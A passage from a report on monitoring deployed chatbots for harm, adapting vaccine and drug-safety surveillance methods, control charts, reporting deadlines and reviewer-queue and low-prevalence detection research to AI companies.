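Testing too early can waste part of the allowed false-alarm rate. Kulldorff and Silva (2015), in *Continuous Post-Market Sequential Safety Surveillance with Minimum Events to Signal*, note that a continuous test may raise an alarm after only one or two events. They found that requiring a minimum number of events can shorten the average time to an alarm and make the test more likely to detect a real risk. Ruling out these early alarms lets researchers set a lower threshold for later ones without raising the overall false-alarm rate.

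Silva and Kulldorff measured speed and sample size, not the cost of reviewers' time, so their results don't mean that people should read conversations continuously. Running the test again costs almost nothing once the labels exist, but producing labels may cost thousands of dollars. A company can therefore decide how many conversations people read based on cost, as in the previous section, and update its charts whenever reviewers finish a batch. If reviewers read 200 conversations each weekday, the company should add their results to the chart each evening rather than waiting for Friday's meeting.

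Vaccine researchers also have to work with the data they receive. Of the 18 studies reviewed in *Real-Time Pharmacovigilance*, ten tested weekly and five tested monthly. *Active Surveillance for COVID-19 Vaccine Safety Using Sequential Analysis in Korea* describes monthly tests that compared the rate of illness after vaccination with the normal rate.

Frequent testing can't make up for a lack of cases. Maro and colleagues' workshop included a British trial of monitoring for Guillain–Barré syndrome, a rare nerve disorder, after flu vaccination. The records covered about half a million vaccinated people each winter, but monitoring had a better than 80 percent chance of detecting an increase only if the risk had roughly quadrupled or more. If a check raises no alarm, that is therefore weak evidence that a rare harm has not become more common.

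A large trial of a rotavirus vaccine used both continuous monitoring and scheduled analyses. According to *Evaluating the safety of a rotavirus vaccine*, the continuous monitoring was meant to catch an early rise in intussusception, a dangerous bowel blockage, while the scheduled analyses had to show that the vaccine was safe enough to license. The evidence was still insufficient after the planned 60,000 participants, so the researchers enrolled another 10,000. A company can likewise use alarms to find trouble early and scheduled reviews to establish how common a harm is.

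### Trials on AI models

Prathapan, Samala and colleagues, mainly from the US Food and Drug Administration, tested CUSUM charts on a model that looks for cancer in mammograms. In *Quantifying input data drift in medical machine learning models*, they ran the model on 100 cancer-free exams a day for 60 simulated days, then applied a noise filter to the images for another 60 days, as if a clinic had changed its equipment settings. The filter raised specificity from 83.7 to 87.6 percent. Over 1,000 repetitions, one version of the chart detected the change in about four days, with 990 days between false alarms. A lower threshold cut the delay to about three days but caused a false alarm every 285 days.

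The rise in specificity deserved a review even though it looked like an improvement. The data contained too few cancers to monitor how many the model missed, so the researchers couldn't tell whether it was also missing more of them.

They also simulated a smaller drop, of 0.6 standard deviations in a model's daily score. On average, one chart detected it in 26.5 days, while another with the same threshold but a larger K took 184 days. The second chart produced far fewer false alarms but was close to useless for a change this small, because its K was one standard deviation, which suits changes of about two standard deviations.

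*Monitoring the calibration of probability forecasts* (Franck, Driscoll and colleagues, 2025) uses a CUSUM, or cumulative sum, to monitor whether a model's stated probabilities match what happens. If the model gives 20 percent to each of many events, about a fifth of them should occur. The user specifies the error to watch for, such as true odds that are twice the model's, which would make the true probability 33 percent when the model says 20. For that forecast, an event that occurs adds ln(0.333/0.2), or about 0.51, to the sum, and one that doesn't adds ln(0.667/0.8), or about −0.18. At every step the researchers simulate 5,000 sets of outcomes from a well-calibrated model to set the limit that gives the desired false-alarm rate.

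In simulations with one forecast at a time, the chart detected doubled odds after an average of 37 forecasts and raised a false alarm after an average of about 230. Franck and colleagues also tried it on a classifier that distinguishes vehicles from animals. The classifier's raw confidence scores were badly calibrated, and the sum grew without limit. After they corrected the scores, the chart raised no alarm across 10,000 images. The method needs only forecasts and outcomes, so a company could use it on an automated check that gives each conversation a probability of harm. Reviewers' judgments of a random sample would provide the outcomes, and an alarm would mean the check's scores no longer match those judgments.

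The choice of measurement can affect the delay as much as the choice of chart. *Designing monitoring strategies for deployed machine learning algorithms* (Feng, Subbaswamy and colleagues, 2024) studies a model that predicts which patients will return to hospital within 30 days. If doctors trust the model, they arrange follow-up appointments for high-risk patients, and some of those patients stay well as a result, which makes the model look less accurate. A chatbot company has the same problem if its check blocks replies or alerts reviewers, since this prevents some of the harm that would have shown the check was right.

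Feng and colleagues considered monitoring the share of predictions that came true, the same share within groups of patients, and whether the predicted risks were too extreme for any group. They considered each measure with ordinary hospital data and with data from patients assigned to follow-up at random. They simulated a sudden change in 12 situations, limiting the chance of a false alarm to 10 percent over 4,000 time points.

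Among the methods that corrected for the doctors' response, monitoring for extreme predictions was consistently the most likely to detect the change. Random assignment helped only in some situations. An uncorrected chart was sometimes the fastest to detect it and sometimes among the slowest. But an alarm about extreme predictions is harder to interpret, because it may come from one small group or from a model that was poorly calibrated from the start.

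For language models in general use, the case for control charts still rests mostly on theory. *Sequential Statistical Inference for Large Language Models* (Xie, 2026) proposes sequential alarms for shifts in hallucination rates, refusals and fairness. Xie also emphasizes that a model's interactions depend on one another, while simple control limits assume they are independent. If one distressed user has ten conversations in a day, ten flags may represent a single case. Counting each user once a day removes much of this problem. Zwetsloot and colleagues describe a more general method, predicting each measurement from earlier ones and charting the prediction errors.

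### Late labels and busy weekends

Reviewers may take days to judge a flag, so a count of confirmed cases always looks low for the most recent days. Researchers in the British vaccine trial corrected for a similar lag by lowering the number of cases they expected. For example, if doctors usually recorded 70 percent of cases within 30 days, the researchers would compare the 30-day count with 70 percent of the normal total. A company whose reviewers confirm 60 percent of cases within a day can likewise compare yesterday's count with 60 percent of the normal daily total.

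Labels can also change after a test has used them. Suppose each of four illnesses had a one-in-three chance of falling in the weeks just after vaccination. The chance that all four did is 1.2 percent, so that result would look alarming. If doctors later find that one fell outside those weeks, only three remain, and the chance of three or more is 11 percent. Silva and Maro (2026), in *Robust Alpha Spending for Unstable Data*, simulated longer surveillance and found that three such errors raised the chance of a false alarm from about 5 to 18 percent.

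Their solution is to decide in advance how many errors to allow for and raise the threshold accordingly. Allowing for three errors brought the chance of a false alarm back down to about 4 percent. But if no errors occurred, detecting a doubled risk took 78 events on average instead of 53. For a serious harm, a company may prefer to call reviewers based on provisional labels, since checking those labels is part of the reviewers' job.

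Usage also varies with the calendar. Suppose flattery normally occurs in 5 percent of weekday conversations and 6 percent of weekend ones. With 1,000 conversations a day, weekends alone would trigger a false alarm about every six weeks on a Shewhart chart with weekday limits. The company can avoid this by comparing Saturdays with earlier Saturdays. School terms and holidays are harder to account for because a new product has no data from previous years.

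### Resetting the baseline after a release

Every chart needs a period of normal data to set its baseline. In the rare-harm example, 30 days of sampling produce about 30 cases, enough to estimate the rate only to within about 18 percent. If the company estimates the normal rate at 0.1 percent but it is really 0.12 percent, false alarms come about every two months instead of every five. Zwetsloot and colleagues warn that a chart needs an impractically large sample to perform as well as one whose baseline is known exactly.

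A release can make the old baseline obsolete, but the company should compare the new version with that baseline before replacing it. Otherwise, any harmful behavior in the release becomes part of the new baseline. *RADE* (2026), a framework for deploying language models, recommends testing each update on a permanent set of requests and a fresh set, then measuring how often the type of outcome changes between versions, for instance from answering to refusing. If 100 of 2,000 requests have a different outcome, the rate is 5 percent, and one reviewer can read all 100 in a day. Running the old version twice shows how many differences come from chance.

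This measure misses changes within a type of outcome. A supportive answer and one that encourages a delusion both count as answers, so *RADE* recommends scoring answers for correctness too.

The company can also make its chart more sensitive after a release by starting the CUSUM at half its threshold instead of zero. In the rare-harm example, starting at 2.3 cuts the average delay from about 3,100 conversations to 2,000 if the release has tripled the harm rate. The average time to a false alarm falls by only about 5 percent. *Time Weighted Control Charts in Phase II* recommends the same head start after a repair, in case the repair didn't work.

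Between releases, some charts automatically update their baseline with each measurement that raises no alarm. This saves work, but a slow increase can become part of the baseline. Zwetsloot and colleagues instead recommend regularly checking whether recent data still fit the original baseline. They say researchers have yet to work out how often to check, but that a rise in false alarms is one reason to do so.

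## How does drug safety decide when to look and whom to tell?

A control chart compares the latest count of a harm with its normal rate. Drug regulators often can't calculate that rate, because they learn of many side effects only if a doctor or patient reports them, and they may not know how many people took the drug. So they have developed other ways to find suspicious patterns, and rules for who is told about them and by when. Specialists call this work *pharmacovigilance*.

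Trials can't replace monitoring after approval because they are too small to reliably detect rare side effects. Balendran, Benchoufi and colleagues (2024) note in *Algorithmovigilance, lessons from pharmacovigilance* that studies during a drug's development generally have no more than 3,000 participants. By the rule of three, a side effect that no participant had could still affect up to one patient in 1,000.

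### From a doctor's report to a changed label

In 2025 the EU's drug safety committee assessed a possible link between the antidepressant vortioxetine and hallucinations, and recommended updating the drug's label. The case is one of 60 in the European Medicines Agency's (EMA) *2025 Annual Report on EudraVigilance* (2026). EudraVigilance is the EU's database of suspected side effects. A finding like this could begin with a doctor whose patient hallucinates after starting the drug.

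A doctor who suspects that a drug has caused a reaction reports it to the national regulator or the company that sells the drug. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2025/1466* (2025) requires the report to include only an identifiable reporter, an identifiable patient, a suspected reaction and the name of the medicine. The regulator or company then sends the report to EudraVigilance, the EU's database of suspected drug reactions.

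Software regularly summarizes the reports on each substance, and specialists look through the summaries. If a pattern seems worrying, they decide whether the evidence justifies further analysis, a step called *validation*. For drugs authorized for the whole EU, such as vortioxetine, EMA's own team does this. The safety committee then carries out the *assessment*, which asks whether the drug probably causes the reaction and what to do about it. EMA's *Questions & answers on signal management* (2026) gives most of the recipients and times below:

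| What moves on | Who receives it | Usual or maximum time |
|---|---|---|
| Report of a serious reaction | EudraVigilance, open to EMA and national regulators | 15 days |
| Validated signal | The committee member responsible for the drug | 30 days to confirm it |
| Confirmed signal | The full safety committee | Its next meeting |
| Request for more data | The company's designated safety officer | 2 months to answer |
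| The company's answer | The safety committee | 60 days to assess it |
| Recommendation to change the label | EMA's main medicines committee, then the public | Published within a month of the safety committee's meeting |
| Published wording | Every company selling the substance | 2 or 3 months to apply for the change, in a 2018 example |

The steps from validation to the company's application take eight or nine months, not counting the wait for meetings. Monthly screening delays validation by only about two weeks on average, so weekly screening would barely shorten the total. But much of the time goes to gathering evidence, and the committee can set shorter deadlines or recommend urgent restrictions when a risk is grave.

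EMA also tells companies with medicines in the EU's product database which signals are on the agenda a week before each committee meeting, so they hear about a signal before it is settled. The final recommendation normally covers every product containing the substance, including generics, because the same ingredient is likely to carry the same risk in each of them.

### How a suspicious ratio works

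To find patterns without knowing how many people take a drug, regulators use *disproportionality analysis*. It asks whether a harm makes up an unusually large share of the reports about one drug. Here is an invented example:

| | Reports that mention the harm | Other reports | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| The drug | 12 | 388 | 400 |
| All other drugs | 60 | 7,940 | 8,000 |

The harm appears in 3 percent of reports about the drug and 0.75 percent of reports about other drugs, so the *proportional reporting ratio* is 3/0.75, or 4. If the drug were like the others, about three of its 400 reports would mention the harm. A similar measure, the *reporting odds ratio*, divides 12/388 by 60/7,940 and gives 4.1.

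One common rule is to look closer if at least three reports mention the harm, the ratio is at least 2, and a chi-squared statistic is at least 4. That statistic measures how far the counts differ from what chance would produce, and here it is about 20. Another is to look closer if the lower end of the ratio's 95 percent interval is above 1. Here the interval runs from 2.2 to 7.4.

These rules can flag a harm very early. If a new drug has only 40 reports and three mention the harm, the ratio is already 10. But a regulator screening thousands of drugs for hundreds of reactions will get many high ratios by chance, so a person has to read the reports behind each one.

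Even a ratio that isn't due to chance doesn't prove that the drug caused the reaction. EMA's *Signal management* points out that the patient's illness or another medicine may have caused it. Severe depression can itself cause hallucinations, so an antidepressant will have more reports of them than a skin cream.

The reports are also a poor sample of what happens to patients. *Application of Language Models for the Analysis of Adverse Drug Events* (2026) notes that voluntary reporting substantially undercounts harm, partly because doctors have little time and the reporting process is complicated. If doctors reported one case in 20 for every drug and every reaction, the 12 reports would represent 240 cases and the ratio would still be right. But if they were twice as likely to report this harm when they suspected this drug, a true ratio of about 2 would appear to be about 4.

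Publicity can have the same effect. Suppose a news story prompts 12 more patients to report the harm. The drug now has 24 such reports out of 412, and its ratio rises to 7.8, although it is no more dangerous than before. Publicity about a different drug can hide a real problem. Suppose instead that a story about another drug brings in 240 reports of the same harm for that drug. The share among other drugs rises to 3.6 percent, and the first drug's ratio falls to 0.8. Specialists call this *masking*, and an EU working group has studied whether COVID-19 reports had this effect.

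Duplicates add to the errors, since a doctor, a patient and a company may all report the same case. In 2025 EMA checked 202,820 pairs of possible duplicates. Even with clean data, the ratio can't measure how common a harm is, because the 12 reports could come from 10,000 patients taking the drug or from ten million.

EMA keeps a list of *designated medical events*, which are inherently serious and often caused by medicines, and gives reports of them special attention regardless of the statistics. An AI company could similarly read every report of suicide or child abuse, even if such reports are no more common than usual.

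### How often the suspicions are right

In 2025 EMA's team reviewed 1,201 potential signals in detail. About 68 percent came from screening EudraVigilance and 27 percent from the scientific literature, with most of the rest coming from other regulators. The team closed 894 without validating them, sent 33 to the safety committee, kept watching 99, and was still working on 175 at the end of the year.

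The committee assessed 60 signals that year, including 27 from national regulators, and finished assessing 39 of them. Twenty-six led to a label update and one to a formal review of the medicine, and the committee thought routine monitoring was enough for the other 12. If EMA's 33 signals eventually lead to action at the same rate, about 23 of its 1,201 potential signals, or 2 percent, will have led to action. Citeline, a trade publisher, reports a similarly steep drop for the committee's first six years, when 26,000 potential signals led to 453 recommendations, just over half of them for label changes.

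A precision of 2 percent is workable because the team reviewed only about five potential signals per working day. These figures don't measure recall, since nobody knows how many real side effects produced no signal. A label change also doesn't prove that a drug causes a side effect, because regulators may warn doctors about a link that is only reasonably likely.

It is harder to say how much sooner screening finds a harm. For evidence of timely detection, EMA cites a 2010 study by Alvarez and colleagues, who used past EudraVigilance data to test whether statistical methods could have detected signals earlier. Studies like this can only include side effects that somebody eventually found.

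Individual cases vary widely. An item in Pink Sheet's *Pharma's Well-Intentioned 'Improvements' To ICSRs Causing Problems In EudraVigilance* reports that EMA suspended use of a chikungunya vaccine in older people after 17 reports of serious reactions, two of them fatal. Doctors have prescribed clozapine, an antipsychotic, since the 1970s, but in 2025 the committee assessed three new signals about it and recommended label updates for all three.

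One reporting channel produced very little. From February 2018, companies selling certain drugs had to screen the EudraVigilance database themselves and notify regulators separately of any signal they validated. By December 2025, regulators had received 61 such notices, judged 13 valid and confirmed one. The EU has since dropped the requirement. According to EMA's *Questions and Answers on Implementing Regulation (EU) 2025/1466* (2026), companies now use the database alongside their other sources, update labels based on what they find and describe it in their periodic reports. They must still notify regulators in writing if a signal may be urgent.

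### Why the deadlines differ

Drug safety uses several deadlines and intervals at once:

| What is reported or checked | US | EU |
|---|---|---|
| One serious reaction | 15 days, if it is also unexpected | 15 days |
| Other single reactions | In the next periodic report | 90 days |
| Screening of the database | No fixed interval since 2016 | Every one, three or six months, depending on the substance |
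| Periodic safety report | Every three months for three years, then yearly | Every six months at first, lengthening to every three years |

The 15-day limit exists for cases where one report may change what doctors should do. The US Code of Federal Regulations' *Postmarketing reporting of adverse drug experiences* defines a reaction as serious if it results in death, hospitalization, lasting disability or a birth defect, among other outcomes. A reaction is unexpected if the label doesn't list it, or lists only a milder or less specific one. For example, if the label mentions only raised liver enzymes, the death of liver tissue is still unexpected. Another case of a reaction already on the label rarely changes anyone's decision, so it can wait for the periodic report. Distributors and other firms named on the label can report a serious case to the main company instead of the US Food and Drug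 Administration (FDA), but they must do so within five days.

Problems with a drug already on pharmacy shelves are more urgent because patients could take it today. The Code of Federal Regulations' *Other postmarketing reports* gives companies three working days to send the responsible FDA district office certain information about distributed drugs, such as contamination or a labeling mix-up. They can report by telephone.

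Drug companies in the US once had to send an expedited report when a known reaction became more frequent, but the FDA revoked that requirement in 1997 (Federal Register, 1997). Without knowing how many people took a drug, it is hard to tell a rising risk from rising sales. AI companies usually know how many conversations they had, so an alarm for rising frequency makes more sense for them.

Regulators have moved away from screening every drug at the same interval. A 2007 law required the FDA to screen its database every two weeks, and a 2016 law removed that interval. According to FDA's *New Safety Information or Potential Signals of Serious Risks*, the agency still publishes a list of new potential signals every quarter, with a warning that listing a drug doesn't mean it causes the harm. EU law requires the screening frequency to be proportionate to the known risks, the potential risks and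 the need for more information. EMA's figures for 2025 imply that its software produced summaries for roughly 640 substances every month, 1,290 every three months and 830 every six months.

Periodic reports collect everything that was too minor or too familiar to report immediately. They can become less frequent because, as evidence accumulates, each new period changes the estimate less. Suppose 10,000 new patients take a drug each quarter and none experiences a particular harm. After one quarter, the upper limit on the harm's rate is 3 in 10,000. A second quarter halves it. After twelve quarters the limit is 0.25 in 10,000, and the thirteenth lowers it only to 0.23.

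Old drugs can still surprise doctors, as the signals for clozapine show. The longer interval applies only to the periodic report, and the 15-day deadline still covers serious new reactions, however old the drug is.

### Applying these methods to AI

Several groups have proposed something similar for AI. *A normative framework for artificial intelligence as a sociotechnical system in healthcare* argues that AI needs an equivalent of drug surveillance because its performance depends on local conditions and people may use it on patients it wasn't meant for. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) proposes a system for developers and users to report incidents to the government. Balendran and colleagues go into the most detail, adapting five drug safety practices to AI in healthcare. These are arguments by analogy, and none tests whether the borrowed methods find harm sooner.

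AI companies can get the missing denominator, the total number of conversations, from their logs. If a check finds 12 harmful conversations out of 400,000 with a new model and 60 out of 8 million with older ones, the harm is four times as common with the new model. Complaints prompted by a news story can't inflate this ratio, because it compares actual rates, though the story may still change what people talk to the chatbot about. The company also doesn't have to wait for anyone to report a harm that its software can recognize.

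Logs don't show what happens after a conversation ends, such as whether a user followed dangerous advice. If a company publishes its model's weights, it also has no logs from people who run the model on their own computers. For these harms the company depends on reports from users, relatives, doctors and other businesses, which have the same weaknesses as reports about drugs. Disproportionality analysis is still useful for these reports. If 3 percent of complaints about a new version mention paranoia, compared with 0.75 percent for older versions, someone should read the complaints that mention it.

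Balendran and colleagues recommend that reports about AI include the software version, the hardware, the other systems involved and the events leading up to the error. These details serve the same purpose as the lot number in a drug report. They could have helped Anthropic trace its routing error of August 2025, which at first sent about 0.8 percent of Sonnet 4 requests to the wrong servers. Suppose each complaint had recorded which server gave the answer, and 8 percent of complaints had involved those servers. Answers from those servers would then have been about eleven times as likely as others to draw a complaint, and the engineers would have known to look there.

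Such a comparison only works if everyone uses the same categories. Drug reports use a shared medical dictionary called MedDRA, so that a doctor in Spain and a company in Japan record the same reaction under the same term. If one reviewer files an AI conversation under "delusion" and another files a similar one under "sycophancy", each count may be too small to stand out. Balendran and colleagues call for common vocabularies for the data and models involved, but an AI company would also need a common vocabulary for harms.

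The cause of a software fault is often easier to test than the cause of a patient's reaction. A doctor can stop a drug to see whether the reaction goes away and, if it is safe, give the drug again to see whether it returns. For AI, Balendran and colleagues suggest trying to reproduce the error and then removing or changing one component at a time. A company can run the same prompt hundreds of times with and without a suspect instruction, at no risk to anyone. This can establish that the instruction makes the model encourage delusions more often, but investigators would still need medical records and judgment to determine whether the model caused a particular user's breakdown.

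Drug safety also offers a principle for deciding which companies to tell. A signal usually concerns an active substance, so it applies to all the products that contain it. Similarly, many businesses build products on the same AI model, so a fault that one finds may affect the others. *Large language models require a new form of oversight* (Kellogg, Ye and colleagues, 2025) likewise argues for monitoring a model by its capabilities. If a hospital finds that a model leaves drug allergies out of its summaries, the model's developer should warn everyone who uses it to summarize medical records.

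### Restarting the interval after a change

A drug's periodic reports can become less frequent because the tablets sold this year are essentially the same as last year's. Evidence from twelve quarters can therefore be added together. When a chatbot switches to a new model, much of the evidence about the old one no longer applies. For a harm the new model may have introduced, the count of safe conversations restarts at zero.

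US drug rules let the FDA put a company back on quarterly reports, for instance after approving a major supplement, which is a substantial change to an approved drug. AI systems routinely undergo substantial changes.

Suppose a company reviews its chatbot one week after launch and doubles the gap after each clean review, so that reviews fall in weeks 1, 3, 7, 15 and 31. It also switches to a new model every eight weeks. The third model, in use from week 16 to week 24, would get no scheduled review. If the company restarts the sequence at each switch, every model gets reviews one, three and seven weeks after its release. This takes three reviews every eight weeks, compared with eight on a fixed weekly schedule.

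For some harms, the company can lengthen the interval between reviews much sooner than a drug regulator could, because a chatbot with a million conversations a day accumulates evidence quickly. If a perfect check found no case of a harm on the first day after a release, the upper limit on its rate would be three in a million. Real checks make mistakes, so the actual limit would be higher, but a week of data could still resolve much of the uncertainty about harms that are visible in one conversation. Emotional dependence may take months to develop, and the company cannot learn from the first week's traffic, however heavy, how users will be doing after six months. Reviews of slow harms therefore need to follow the same users across several releases, even if that makes it unclear which version was responsible.

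The company also has to decide which changes are major. *Compliance-by-Design in an AI-Enabled Platform for Early Crohn Disease Interception* recommends that a monitoring plan, written before deployment, name the review frequency, the people responsible, the escalation routes and the conditions for withdrawing a version. It also warns that a change that looks minor in the code may alter the clinical risk. The sentence Anthropic added to make its coding assistant more concise is an example of a small edit that was a major change. How much the answers change when both versions receive the same prompts is therefore a better guide than the size of the edit.

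A restart shouldn't depend only on the company's list of changes, which can miss large ones, as Zara's did. If a control chart shows a lasting shift that nobody can explain, the company should go back to the short interval as if it had released a new version.

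## How many cases can human reviewers judge well?

A schedule of reviews and alarms works only if people can read the cases they receive and judge them correctly. Suppose 100 of a chatbot's million daily conversations are harmful, and an automated check catches 95 percent of them but also flags 0.1 percent of harmless conversations. It flags 95 harmful conversations and about 1,000 harmless ones, so about 9 percent of the flagged conversations are harmful. Reading all 1,095 at five minutes each takes about 91 hours a day, a full day's work for eleven or twelve people.

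Nearly all of this work comes from false alarms. Raising recall to 100 percent would add five flags a day. Halving the false-alarm rate would remove 500, cut reading time to 50 hours and raise precision to 16 percent. For half the flags to be correct, the check could flag only about one in 10,500 harmless conversations.

### Why waiting times soar near full load

Suppose flags arrive at random moments, and review times vary widely around an average of five minutes. For a single reviewer who is busy a fraction ρ of the time, queueing theory gives:

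average wait = 5 minutes × ρ/(1 − ρ)

When a reviewer is busy half the time, flags wait five minutes on average. The wait rises to 20 minutes when the reviewer is busy 80 percent of the time, 95 minutes at 95 percent, and over eight hours at 99 percent. It rises so steeply because reviewers clear backlogs during quiet spells, and near full load there are hardly any, so one backlog runs into the next.

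Teams share the load better, but they have the same problem. The 1,095 daily flags are enough to keep 3.8 reviewers busy around the clock:

| Reviewers on duty | Time spent reading | Average wait | Average wait with 10% more flags |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 95% | 23 minutes | Grows without limit |
| 5 | 76% | 2 minutes | 4 minutes |
| 6 | 63% | Half a minute | 1 minute |

Adding a fifth reviewer cuts the wait by over 90 percent, but even five may be too few at busy times. If flags arrive in the evening at one and a half times the average rate, a team of five falls behind by about eight flags an hour.

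Someone in immediate danger shouldn't wait behind routine flags. Suppose 5 percent of flags, about 55 a day, look urgent, and reviewers always take these first. With four reviewers on duty, urgent flags wait just over a minute on average, and the average wait for the others rises only from 23 minutes to 24. This works because few flags are marked urgent. If the software marked 90 percent of them as urgent, the urgent flags would wait nearly eight minutes and the rest over two and a half hours.

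A company that uses a priority queue still needs spare capacity. If flags rise by 10 percent and the company still has four reviewers on duty, they reach urgent flags quickly, but the ordinary queue grows every day, and some of the flags in it will be dangerous conversations that the software ranked too low. Specialists need spare time too. If each of the 55 urgent flags takes a clinician 20 minutes, a single clinician on duty is busy 76 percent of the time and the average wait is over an hour. With two on duty, the average wait is under four minutes.

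### What people miss when harm is rare

People are more likely to miss what they are looking for when it is rare. In a 2005 experiment by Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner, participants missed 7 percent of targets when a target was present in half of the trials, 16 percent when it was present in a tenth and 30 percent when it was present in a hundredth, according to *The optimal use of computer aided detection to find low prevalence cancers*. *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect* lists later experiments that found the same effect with luggage scans, road hazards and medical images.

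People can miss extremely rare targets far more often than less rare ones. The Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed* describes a game in which players looked for 78 kinds of illegal items. They spotted 92 percent of those that appeared more than 1 percent of the time, but only 27 percent of those that appeared less than 0.15 percent of the time.

Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013), in *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*, tested whether radiologists in a working clinic miss more cancers when cancer is rare. Over nine months, they added 50 mammograms with cancer and 50 without to the normal workload of 14 radiologists, which brought the share of cases with cancer to about 1 percent. The radiologists missed 30 percent of the added cancers. Six of them later read all 100 mammograms in a single session, knowing it was a study, and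 missed 12 percent. Of the 15 cancers missed in the clinic, seven were found by all six. The two settings also differed in other ways, but the radiologists seem unlikely to have taken less care over what they believed were real patients.

In simple laboratory tasks, part of the low-prevalence effect comes from people answering "absent" out of habit, and they catch these slips if they can correct their answers. But Chen and Howe (2016), in *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols*, note that letting people correct their answers doesn't help in harder searches. Caruso, Fox and colleagues (2026), in *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect*, combined 62 comparisons from 29 publications. When targets were rare, people became much more reluctant to say they had seen one, but their ability to tell targets from other items did not reliably change. There was no significant difference between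 professionals and novices. Smaller studies tended to report larger effects, so the published average may be too high.

Caruso and colleagues also found that reluctance was stronger when people learned after every answer whether they had been right. With rare targets, most of that feedback confirms that "absent" was correct. In some sorting tasks without feedback, people do the opposite and start counting milder cases as clear ones become scarce. So a reviewer who never learns whether a judgment was right could become stricter over months without noticing.

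*Too Much of the Same* (Pesenti, Teso and colleagues, 2026) describes another kind of error. In the study, 226 people each classified 150 images of galaxies that software had passed on to humans. Participants whose images came mostly from one class were less accurate on that class than participants with a balanced set. The researchers suspect that a long run of the same answer made people doubt their judgment. In a queue where 91 percent of flags are false alarms, the equivalent mistake is calling a harmless conversation harmful.

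These experiments used images. Reading a transcript is slower and more deliberate, so the miss rates may not apply to people who review chatbot conversations. They are still a good reason for a company to measure how often its own reviewers miss real cases.

### Alert fatigue and disagreement

Computer security teams have dealt with long queues of false alarms for decades. *Cry Wolf* (2020) notes that systems for detecting intruders often produce over 95 percent false alarms. *AI-Driven Security Alert Screening and Alert Fatigue Mitigation in Security Operations Centers* (Ndichu, Ban and colleagues, 2026) cites measurements from one large site where about 0.01 percent of daily alerts related to real attacks. An analyst there who read 100 alerts a day would see a real one about once every 100 working days.

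According to Ndichu and colleagues, overloaded analysts cope by silencing whole categories of alert, skimming for high severity scores and relying too much on the scores their tools assign. An attacker can exploit each of these habits. The evidence that analysts' judgment gets worse comes largely from their own reports, and *Cry Wolf* found few experiments that had measured the decline.

Ndichu and colleagues define alert fatigue using three quantities that a chatbot company could also track: the share of alerts that nobody judges, the false-alarm rate, and the fall in reviewers' accuracy during a shift. To measure the fall in accuracy, the company would have to give reviewers cases with known answers throughout the shift.

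Reviewers also disagree when they are fresh. The clinicians who rated ChatGPT's replies disagreed, and the two reviewers of Zara's interviews differed by 0.79 standard deviations. *Throwaway Accounts and Moderation on Reddit* (2025) found human moderators' decisions generally fair, but notes that moderators may differ in how they handle gray areas. In *Inter-observer variability in mammography screening*, eight radiologists read mammograms in pairs. Even with a second reader's help, individual radiologists found between 62 and 77 percent of cancers. If a company sends a conversation to whichever reviewer is free, the result may depend on the reviewer.

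### Planted cases and second opinions

Many obvious ways to help people catch rare cases have failed. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* describes seven experiments in which Wolfe and colleagues tried methods including forcing people to answer more slowly and having two people search together. Only one method helped people find more rare targets, and false alarms also rose with it. The researchers inserted bursts of trials in which targets were common and participants were told whether they had been right.

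Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, found that scattering known cases through the work was about as effective as a burst. Participants looked for a letter T in 250 displays, a tenth of which contained one. Adding 50 displays that always contained a T, with feedback after each, increased detection in the other 250 without raising false alarms. In a later experiment with two targets, T and O, planting cases of only one letter didn't improve detection of the other. Planting obvious threats of violence is therefore unlikely to help reviewers notice a user who is quietly planning suicide.

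Airports use a similar system, in which software inserts fake weapons into scans of real luggage and notifies screeners when they find one. Screeners whose monthly results fall below a standard get more training. A chatbot company could do the same, but reviewers would need time to read the planted cases. Raising the share of real cases in the example queue from 9 to 20 percent would require 155 planted conversations a day and 13 more hours of reading. Raising it to 50 percent would require 905 conversations and 75 hours. With 155 planted conversations a day, each of eleven reviewers would get about 14, enough to estimate a reviewer's miss rate to within about four percentage points after a month. The company would have to exclude planted cases from its harm counts and withdraw them before anyone contacts the police.

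An alternative to planting targets is to have two people read each case. Chen and Howe compared the two methods in a laboratory at equal workload. In one, two people viewed every display and a third settled disagreements. In the other, one person viewed each display and used the time saved to view planted targets, which raised the share of displays with a target from 4 to 44 percent. Planting led people to find more targets and raise more false alarms, but there was no convincing evidence that they became better at telling displays with targets from those without. Each experiment had only seven pairs of initial viewers, so a modest difference could have gone unnoticed.

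Double review has produced modest gains in clinics. In a screening program with 28,636 women, *Cost-Effectiveness of Double Reading versus Single Reading of Mammograms* reports that two readers found 148 cancers (94.8 percent of the total) and one reader found 137 (87.8 percent). Among the eight radiologists above, a second reader raised the average share of cancers found from 63.9 to 68.6 percent. Two breast specialists found 25 of the 37 extra cancers, so it matters who gives the second opinion.

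The rule for combining reviewers' opinions also affects how many harmful conversations they catch. If each reviewer recognizes a harmful conversation with probability p, independently of the others, the majority of three is right with probability p³ + 3p²(1 − p). When p is 0.7 this is 0.78, but when p is 0.4 it is only 0.35, worse than a single reviewer. *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI* (Epping, Caplin and colleagues, 2026) reports this effect among students classifying blood cell images. When only a tenth of the images showed cancer, individual students missed 51 percent of the cancerous cells, and majority votes of seven students missed even more. For rare, serious harms, a case should therefore get a closer look if even one reviewer is concerned.

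Epping and colleagues also ran a field experiment in which 290 people labeled blood cell images for prizes. The unlabeled images, a fifth of which showed cancer, were mixed with images whose correct labels were known. People missed fewer cancers when half of the known images showed cancer than when a fifth did, but they raised more false alarms. Asking for probabilities instead of yes-or-no answers also helped. When a fifth of the known images showed cancer, majority votes on yes-or-no answers missed 28 percent of cancers. Averaging nine people's probabilities and adjusting them using the known images cut the miss rate to about 9 percent, with a false-alarm rate of about 3 percent. Having nine people read every flag in the chatbot example would take over 800 hours a day, so a company could use this method only for a small set of difficult cases.

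### Rotation and grouping

Attention fades quickly. In *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering* (2026), Dewis, Hout and colleagues studied 60 people searching for rare or common targets and attributed most misses of rare ones to wandering attention. In *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), people checked an AI agent's work, which sometimes contained a defect with no visible sign. They resolved 12 of 24 hidden defects right after a visible failure, but only 1 of 11 when one correct task came in between. Participants often remained confident after missing a defect.

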